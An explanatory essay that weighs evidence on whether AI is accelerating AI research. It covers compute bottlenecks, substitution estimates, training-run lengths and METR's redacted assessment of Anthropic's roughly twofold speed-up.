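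Later in 2026, Anthropic assessed a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, and still placed it "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". That comparison covers engineering as well as research, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from judgment.

### If AI learns to choose experiments

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic responds to the sceptics by arguing that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never acquired good judgment. The company estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that part, each of them could steer far more research. If it were 5% of the work, automating the rest could make research at most 20 times faster, compared with at most twice as fast from instant coding.

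To reach that limit, people would have to direct 20 times as much research without making worse choices about what to pursue. They would also have to check the results, and the trouble with code review suggests that checking would take up much of the time they saved. Researchers may also lose a source of ideas, since people often get their next idea from the details of an experiment they ran themselves.

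AI could be useful without matching people's judgment if experiments took few resources. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month and finds five improvements, or one in every 20 experiments. An AI that chose experiments half as well would find one in every 40, so it would find about six if it could run 250 a month. If it chose as well as the team, it would find between 12 and 13. But if experiments take so many resources that the AI can also run only 100 a month, the one with weaker judgment finds only two or three improvements, and good judgment matters much more than fast coding.

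If AI learns to choose experiments as well as good researchers do, most of the sceptics' objection fails. Coding would still be only part of the job, but AI would be doing the other parts too. Anthropic suggests that judgment may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Claude's improvement at proposing next steps fits that prediction, although the test covered single decisions, not whole research programmes.

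Thinking of a new kind of model is harder than choosing well among experiments that resemble past ones, and Lambert and Ord both give reasons to doubt that an AI able to choose well could also think of one. Steady improvement of current methods may be enough to reach superintelligence without such an idea. If it isn't, research could become much faster and still depend on a person or a later model to think of what is missing. In either case, the AI would still need the computing power to run its experiments.

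## Can research speed up without more computing power?

Research can speed up somewhat without more chips, but nobody knows whether it could speed up tenfold. That depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and an attempt to measure this from company data gave opposite answers.

Researchers need experiments because no theory reliably predicts which changes will improve a model. Two ways of filtering training data may look equally sensible, and researchers have to train a model on each to find out which works better. If each test occupies 100 chips for a week, a team with 1,000 chips can run ten tests a week. Coding agents might prepare 50 tests in less than a day, but running them all would still take five weeks.

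Testing on small models saves computing power, but it can mislead researchers about which changes work best in large ones. Suppose change A cuts the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.3 in models of every size. Change B cuts it by a factor of only 1.1 in a small model, but that factor grows by half with each tenfold increase in the scale of training. A looks better in the small test, but at 10,000 times that scale, B cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 5.6, while A still cuts it by 1.3. Testing at several small sizes would reveal B's trend but use more computing power. Other ideas show no trend in small models. For example, training a model to check its own long calculations is pointless until it can follow one.

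### Where the computing power goes

AI companies spend far more on other research and development than on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

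| Company | Period | Computing power for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These estimates are rough. The figure for OpenAI's spending comes from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one family of models whose training cost is especially uncertain. Spending also overstates how much computation goes into experiments, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone finds a bug, whereas engineers keep them busy during a final run. AI could use some of that idle time to get more research out of the same chips.

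The division of computing power between research and customers also changes. OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company with that split could roughly double its computing power for research, without buying more chips, by turning its customers away. It could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for chips.

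Frontier AI companies have kept adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Nobody has yet seen what these companies' researchers would achieve if their computing power stopped growing.

### Combining researchers and chips

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a simple rule for how labour and computing power combine:

speed-up of AI R&D = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

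Here *L* is researcher uplift and *C* is the growth in computing power for research. The rule is a Cobb-Douglas production function, and the weights are Greenblatt's rough judgement. With these weights, 10% more labour speeds up research by about 5%, and 10% more computing power speeds it up by about 4%.

Kwa applied the rule to the uplift of 2.8 that he had calculated from Anthropic's code. If computing power stays the same, *C* is 1 and the speed-up is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace of R&D without more computing power, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5.

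Other estimates give labour less weight. In Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's productivity, Greenblatt guesses that doubling overall AI progress would take an uplift of about 5. This is higher than 3.5, presumably because overall progress also depends on larger training runs, which faster researchers can't supply. Greenblatt thinks a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give about 8. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Greenblatt takes this to mean an uplift of about 40 and finds that very hard to believe.

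If overall progress grows as a fixed power of uplift, these three figures correspond to exponents of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. The differences grow with uplift. A thousandfold uplift would make progress about 20 times as fast with the first exponent, 10 times with the second, and less than 4 times with the third.

Chips also contribute a lot under Greenblatt's rule, as long as companies can buy them. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, with chips contributing a factor of 2.5 and uplift a factor of 2.

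Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for research when AI makes its researchers more productive. This makes it hard to tell from a company's acceleration how fast research could go on fixed chips. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company doubles its computing power to match, research goes twice as fast. Without the extra chips, it would go only 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for these extra chips brings AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration below half.

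### If experiments are irreplaceable

Greenblatt's rule sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ, at 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. The next table keeps Greenblatt's weights and the same stock of chips but varies σ, using the constant-elasticity formula that Kwa applied to coding.

| Researcher uplift | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
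|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.2 | 45 | about 320 |

σ measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. When σ is zero, faster researchers don't speed up research without more chips. At 0.5, research with a fixed supply of chips can go at most 2.2 times as fast, even with millions of AI researchers. Above 1, the fixed supply still slows research but sets no upper limit on its speed.

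At an uplift of 2.8, the speed-up is nearly the same whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Today's gains are therefore very weak evidence about whether research would keep speeding up on the same chips after full automation, when AI might supply a thousand times as much labour.

### Two answers from the same data

Economists can estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using far more of it per researcher, they can presumably replace one with the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this idea to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

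Their basic equation is

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *K* is computing power for research, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of a unit of computing power. A σ of 2 would mean that when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use 2% more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power very good substitutes.

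But computing power may be the wrong thing to count. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each useful experiment needs more computing power as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

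A simplified example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing power falls to a tenth of its old price while wages stay the same, and a company starts using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The company seems to have switched heavily to the cheaper input, which gives a σ of 2. Now suppose its largest training run has also grown a hundredfold. A full-scale experiment then needs 100 times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher cost, as it would if nothing could replace them, so σ is zero.

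Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect gives every company the same number of full-scale experiments every year, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that the ratio varies, because the share of R&D spending that went to final runs was more than twice as large at MiniMax as at OpenAI.

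The estimate of 2.58 rests on somewhat better data, but allowing for the size of the training runs changed it completely. That shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count. The data also end before AI did much research, so even a perfect estimate would describe the trade-off between chips and a few thousand people, which might not be the same for chips and millions of AI researchers.

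A year later, Whitfill and Wu helped write a review of the evidence, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The review calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and offers no newer estimate of σ. It adds that the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments is unclear, because nobody understands well enough how AI researchers differ from human ones.

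### Did better methods need bigger models?

Computing power was growing while past methods improved, so the historical record doesn't settle whether research can speed up without more of it. If past improvements were mostly like change A in the earlier example, similar advances could continue on fixed chips, but if they were mostly like change B, some of the measured progress came from the growth in scale.

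*Algorithmic progress in language models* favoured the first view in 2024. Its statistical analysis allowed for the possibility that better methods change how steeply performance improves as models and datasets grow, but the effect was so small that the paper treated it as negligible.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. It identified advances that help more at larger scale, including the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained far less. The paper adds that limits on computing power would make such advances harder to discover and to use.

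Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale as conclusive. They summarise the paper's estimates for pre-training as a 2.5-fold efficiency gain a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale, which means that efficiency doubles every nine months at the frontier and about every 20 months in small models. A frontier company that stopped adding chips would not necessarily slow to the small-scale rate, because it would still have a very large stock of them. But it would lose the gains that come from applying existing methods at ever larger scales.

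The amount of computing power a developer already has matters too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if methods help equally at every scale, a given advance improves a small developer's model as much as a large one's. If their benefit depends on scale, the improvement from the same amount of computing power may be much greater when that amount is large. A company that automated its research with a million chips might then gain far more from better methods than one with a thousand.

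Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Suppose both are 100, so capability is 10,000. Making the methods ten times better changes nothing, because the company lacks the computing power to use them. If training compute then also rises tenfold, capability rises to a million. If this formula held, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful improvements to find.

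The same economists also give a reason to be less pessimistic. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have larger models. A company with a growing supply of chips has little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed supply. If the supply stopped growing, its researchers would look for such methods, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. On this view, progress in small models has been slower partly because so little effort has gone into them.

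The reply is plausible, but nobody has tested it on frontier models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives two more reasons not to rely on the historical record. Better data may account for most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress, and relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions can change estimates of that progress by nearly a factor of ten.

### Getting more out of each experiment

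In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that automated researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips, for example by running smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 accurately from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. If automated researchers could extrapolate this well in general, they might skip most large experiments.

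Predicting large-scale performance from small tests works best when performance changes smoothly with scale. It would work for change B in the earlier example, because a researcher who tests B at three small sizes can see its advantage growing. Scale-dependent methods are therefore not always a problem for Eth and Davidson's argument. But it is easier to predict how an established design will perform at a larger size than whether an unfamiliar design will overtake it. A wrong prediction also wastes money, because the company discovers the mistake in its final training run.

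Eth and Davidson also expect abundant AI labour to improve the experiments. AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, watch every run and stop it once the answer is clear, and compare each result with everything the company already knows. They could also spend far longer than people do deciding which ideas to test.

Some of these gains run out quickly. If half of a company's experiments fail because of bugs, removing every bug can double the number of useful results only once. Choosing better experiments could help more. If one idea in 20 works, a researcher who always picked the right one would need only a twentieth as many tests. But that would take near-perfect research judgment, and judgment is what current models are worst at. Even then, progress could be at most 20 times as fast unless each experiment also used less computing power.

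Better algorithms may well let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Eth and Davidson imagine researchers using a laptop to train a model as large as GPT-3, which needed a data centre in 2020. Repeated improvements of this kind could keep research accelerating on fixed hardware, because each one would allow more experiments.

This would fail under Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which researchers must test ideas close to the frontier. Better algorithms then help less than they seem to, because the frontier moves as well. Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient and the company uses the gain to build a model with ten times the effective compute. A test at a tenth of the new model's scale takes as many chips as a test at a tenth of the old model's scale did. The company can run ten times as many experiments at the old scale, but no more than before at scales close to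 the new model's.

Eth and Davidson's last answer is to work on things that need few large experiments, such as fine-tuning, prompting, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work with copies of itself. They also suggest that AI researchers might abandon costly training for a new approach based on explicit design. The first suggestion is much more credible, since companies already make large gains from those methods.

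Eth and Davidson accept that all of these workarounds could slow progress, and call the question open. They also concede that earlier researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale only because nobody had worked at that scale before. To account for fixed hardware, they roughly halve their estimate of the returns to research.

### The months-long training run

Even a company with perfect ideas would need time to train a model that uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days. If every generation of AI needs a three-month run, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly researchers come up with ideas.

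Eth and Davidson's main answer is to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Suppose better methods make training 30 times as efficient. On the same chips, a company could make its next run a third as long and still give the new model ten times the effective compute of the previous model. If each run took two-thirds as long as the one before, starting from three months, an endless series of runs would fit into nine months.

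This arithmetic only works if researchers keep finding large enough improvements in ever shorter intervals. They would have less time to experiment before each training run and less time to learn from the resulting model. Each new model would also improve less than it could have with a longer run. But companies already accept smaller training runs to save time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more computing power, but probably chose not to wait because of pressure from competitors.

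A company can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by writing better scaffolding, fine-tuning it briefly or perhaps altering parts of it directly. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. That seems reasonable for the first few rounds of improvement. Whether it holds for longer depends on how far a model can improve before the company has to train a new base model.

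### What a company could measure

AI companies could settle much of this disagreement with information they have or could collect. Whitfill had already called for experiments in a 2025 article with Anson Ho of Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The most direct test would be to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of extra people, or asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

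Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. With Greenblatt's weights, it would make research 1.4 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast if σ is 2, and no manager could guess the speed-up accurately enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase would make research 2.0 and 4.8 times as fast, a difference a company might notice. Agents make such a test possible because a company can increase a team's agent work tenfold by next month, which it can't do with human colleagues.

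How companies divide their research budgets would be another clue to whether thinking can replace experiments. If it easily can, a company should spend a growing share of its budget on running AI researchers as AI labour gets cheaper. If experiments are irreplaceable, most of the money should go to them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted the second pattern, with 35% of the leading company's computing power going to experiments and only 5% to 10% to running the AIs that automate research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That seems to fit the first pattern, but OpenAI's announcement did not make clear what the share was at the start. If it was 0.05%, it would have reached only 5%.

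Outsiders may soon get better figures on how AI companies use their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures for the public to follow, including how computing power is allocated. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that independent auditors verify such disclosures at every leading company, and that companies then face a limit on the computing power they use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The disclosures would show the trade-off between running experiments and running AI researchers only if they reported the computing power for each separately, rather than a single total for R&D.

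Companies could use their old experiments to check which of Whitfill and Wu's two models is more accurate. For each generation of models, a company could look up the smallest test that correctly predicted which changes would help in the final run. If tests of the same size kept working while the final models grew a hundredfold, experiments would need less computing power as algorithms improved, as Eth and Davidson expect. If the tests had to grow a hundredfold too, better algorithms would not relieve the shortage of computing power.

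A company could also use today's methods to train a model with the same computing power it used for a model two years ago. The improvement would show how much better its methods had become at that scale. But researchers discovered those methods while their supply of chips was growing, so the company would also have to hold one team's computing power for experiments constant for a year or more and see whether its discoveries slowed.

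## Has AI already made AI progress faster?

AI has probably already made AI progress faster, at least at Anthropic and on tasks with clear answers. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. The true figures could be much lower or higher. Outsiders can't check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

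Researcher uplift measures how much faster people work with AI. Superintelligence depends on the overall speed-up, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of AI, including the delays from slow experiments and long training runs. Estimating it requires finding out whether progress has accelerated and, if so, how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

The best attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in its analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is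 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to.

### One score for many benchmarks

Models from different years are hard to compare because they rarely take the same tests. By the time a new model arrives, the old benchmarks are too easy for it, and the old models would have scored close to zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts that the model will solve this share of the benchmark:

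1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* sets how sharply the share rises with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty solves half of the benchmark's problems. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This allows two models to be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

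METR used Anthropic's version of this index, called AECI. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that were never released publicly. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that reanalyses METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

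The 95% interval around the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of that range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks. The newest models solve nearly every task on the older benchmarks, so their scores depend on a few hard ones. The harder those tasks are assumed to be compared with the rest, the more progress a model has made by solving half of them. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

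The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading.

Most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They based this partly on evidence that Anthropic would not let them publish. The published estimates of the speedup are all above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but a speedup of 1.1 times would hardly matter, while 2.9 times would be extraordinary.

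### A jump, a slow start or a new method

A single large jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one year a company releases a much larger model that adds another 14 points at once. Scores rise by 29 points that year, but the next year they rise by 15 again. Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors, could have been a jump of this kind.

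Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit that explanation. The unreleased models fit it badly because they continue along the steeper line. The estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, and adding the latest of these models raised it to 1.9. But there could have been both a jump and a steeper slope. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one.

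METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before. That rules out the simplest version of the larger-model explanation. It may not rule out the version dprkay raises, in which Anthropic's computing power grew steadily but the company put unusually little of it into some models and much more into Mythos Preview.

The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving its models before. METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, recent progress would be only 1.45 times as fast as normal.

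A new training method can speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The change began in 2024, when AI did very little AI research, so the index can start rising twice as fast for other reasons. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. Some of the later acceleration may come from Anthropic learning to use the new method well.

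### How METR arrived at 80%

METR could not measure AI's contribution directly, because that would have required a second Anthropic doing the same research without AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute and used its judgment to weigh the other possible causes. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI probably caused most of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. Its figure of about 80% is a subjective guess that it calls substantially uncertain.

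Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the answer either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if the research staff grew faster than before, since hiring at the old rate would have just helped maintain the old pace. Anthropic's total staff seems to have roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, which makes hiring a serious alternative explanation.

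If progress rose to 1.9 times its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also estimate 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The figure surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

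Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their forecasts much earlier. A surprising result is also a reason to check the measurement, but outsiders can't easily do that.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the report's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR said Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

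The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful. If AI is speeding up research while training compute grows at its old rate, Anthropic's methods must be improving much faster than before, and those estimates should show it. Readers can't examine the main alternative explanation either. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, but dprkay points out that it is hidden in the published report.

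METR says that publishing the hidden evidence could let other experts offer their own interpretations, though it might not settle the argument, because much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. It says the public currently has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic says it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

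Some critics also doubt how independent the assessment was. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) mentions METR's close ties to the industry and describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. METR says it accepts no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access and admits it could lose that access in future by criticising redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

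These are reasons for caution, though it isn't obvious whether any bias would overstate or understate progress. Investors may like to hear that progress has doubled, but the same finding brings Anthropic closer to a warning threshold in its safety policy.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

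According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An estimate of 1.97 is below two, but most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a lower number.

Two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, uses that number. Since July 2026 the policy has defined a threshold of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

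1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. This acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the work, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

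METR's guess of 80% easily meets the second condition, which requires only a plausible link to AI. The first is harder to judge because it compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI was much help, whereas METR used the trend over 19 months. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate than that trend at some earlier time, it is further from the threshold than the figure of 1.9 suggests. The condition also covers progress that the company expects, so Anthropic could reach the threshold on a forecast alone.

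### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Researchers' work is only one of the things AI progress depends on, so if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster they would have to be, in three steps.

1. Better research speeds up only one of the two sources of effective compute, the improvement in methods. If methods supply a share *s* of the growth, they have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra settles on 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. This step assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate and that the index is a fair measure of effective compute.
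2. Researchers find better methods by combining labour with computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, so speed rises with the square root of labour. To improve methods 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers need an uplift of 4 to 9. This assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce experiments, which nobody has established.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each further one takes more work. Growth in staff and chips used to offset this. Anthropic can't hire much faster than it did, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift may be about 10. This assumes that improvements get harder to find at a substantial rate, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

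The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. The next table applies the first two steps to the range of values that METR would not have found surprising. It attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI and assumes that methods supply half of the growth in effective compute.

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI alone | Speed of improvement in methods | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 |
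| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 |

The first row would not be surprising, since Kwa (2026) had already estimated an uplift of 2.8 at Anthropic for the second quarter of 2026, which on the same assumptions would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. The middle row requires the uplift to have roughly doubled between the spring and October. That is fast but possible, since the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged had tripled over the two quarters before that. Cotra's figure of 10 would require the uplift to have more than tripled.

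Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A gain in speed can also be larger than the gain in value. In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but raising the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same ratio held for Anthropic's employees, working 12 times as fast would raise the value of their work by 6 to 8 times. That is near the middle row of the table, but two guesses this rough could easily agree by chance.

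### Naam's case that nothing has run away

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the public data. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that AI may have to improve just to maintain that pace. He calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster research is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

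By November he also had published figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their agents do real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these with what the benchmarks predict. The best index scores of 1 September convert to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. His central estimate for OpenAI's agents on real work is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and his estimate for Google's is about 9 minutes, 177 times shorter.

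The low figure for OpenAI is credible. In October, its agents' success rate fell only from 46% to 35% when tasks were twice as long. If it rises just as slowly on shorter tasks, agents reach 80% only on tasks that take about 15 minutes or less. But some delegated tasks may be impossible as stated, or need information the agent doesn't have. If that is true of a fifth of them, even a perfect agent could not do better than 80%.

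The gap is strong evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much real work AI can do. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a system can be far less capable than its scores suggest and still be improving twice as fast as before. Naam does show that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. But the forecast growth was so rapid that progress could fall well short of it and still be faster than in 2024. OpenAI's figures can't show whether progress was faster, because its researchers were already using agents heavily by the spring of 2026.

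METR's time horizons give the doubters a better argument. Steady gains on METR's index correspond roughly to a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, so if the index now rises about twice as fast, horizons should double in about half the time. But METR estimated the doubling time at 89 days in January 2026 and at about 110 days in November (reported by Kinniment and colleagues). The two estimates use different sets of tasks, and the second covers only public models, so they neither refute nor confirm the acceleration at Anthropic.

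A company can also track overall progress itself. In its November report, OpenAI listed its own version of the capabilities index as an output of research, alongside lines of code and numbers of experiments. An index is a better guide to overall progress than code or experiment counts. OpenAI had warned in September that progress probably would not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. But two companies' indices are comparable only if they use similar benchmarks and treat unreleased models the same way.

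### Tasks with clear answers and other work

All of METR's published evidence of acceleration comes from tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. These are also the easiest tasks to train on, since a company can automatically reward a model for each correct answer. Anthropic's scores could therefore rise faster because it got better at this kind of training, while its models improved at vague or messy work no faster than before. METR lists this as one way it could be overstating the acceleration. Epoch AI also warns that progress on hard-to-verify tasks may not have sped up.

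METR's November tests of public models found improvement on work that is hard to score, but they can't show whether that improvement is accelerating. Measuring acceleration takes several years of comparable results, which nobody has for tasks such as designing a useful research project. So there is reasonable evidence of acceleration on well-specified tasks, but almost no evidence either way on other tasks.

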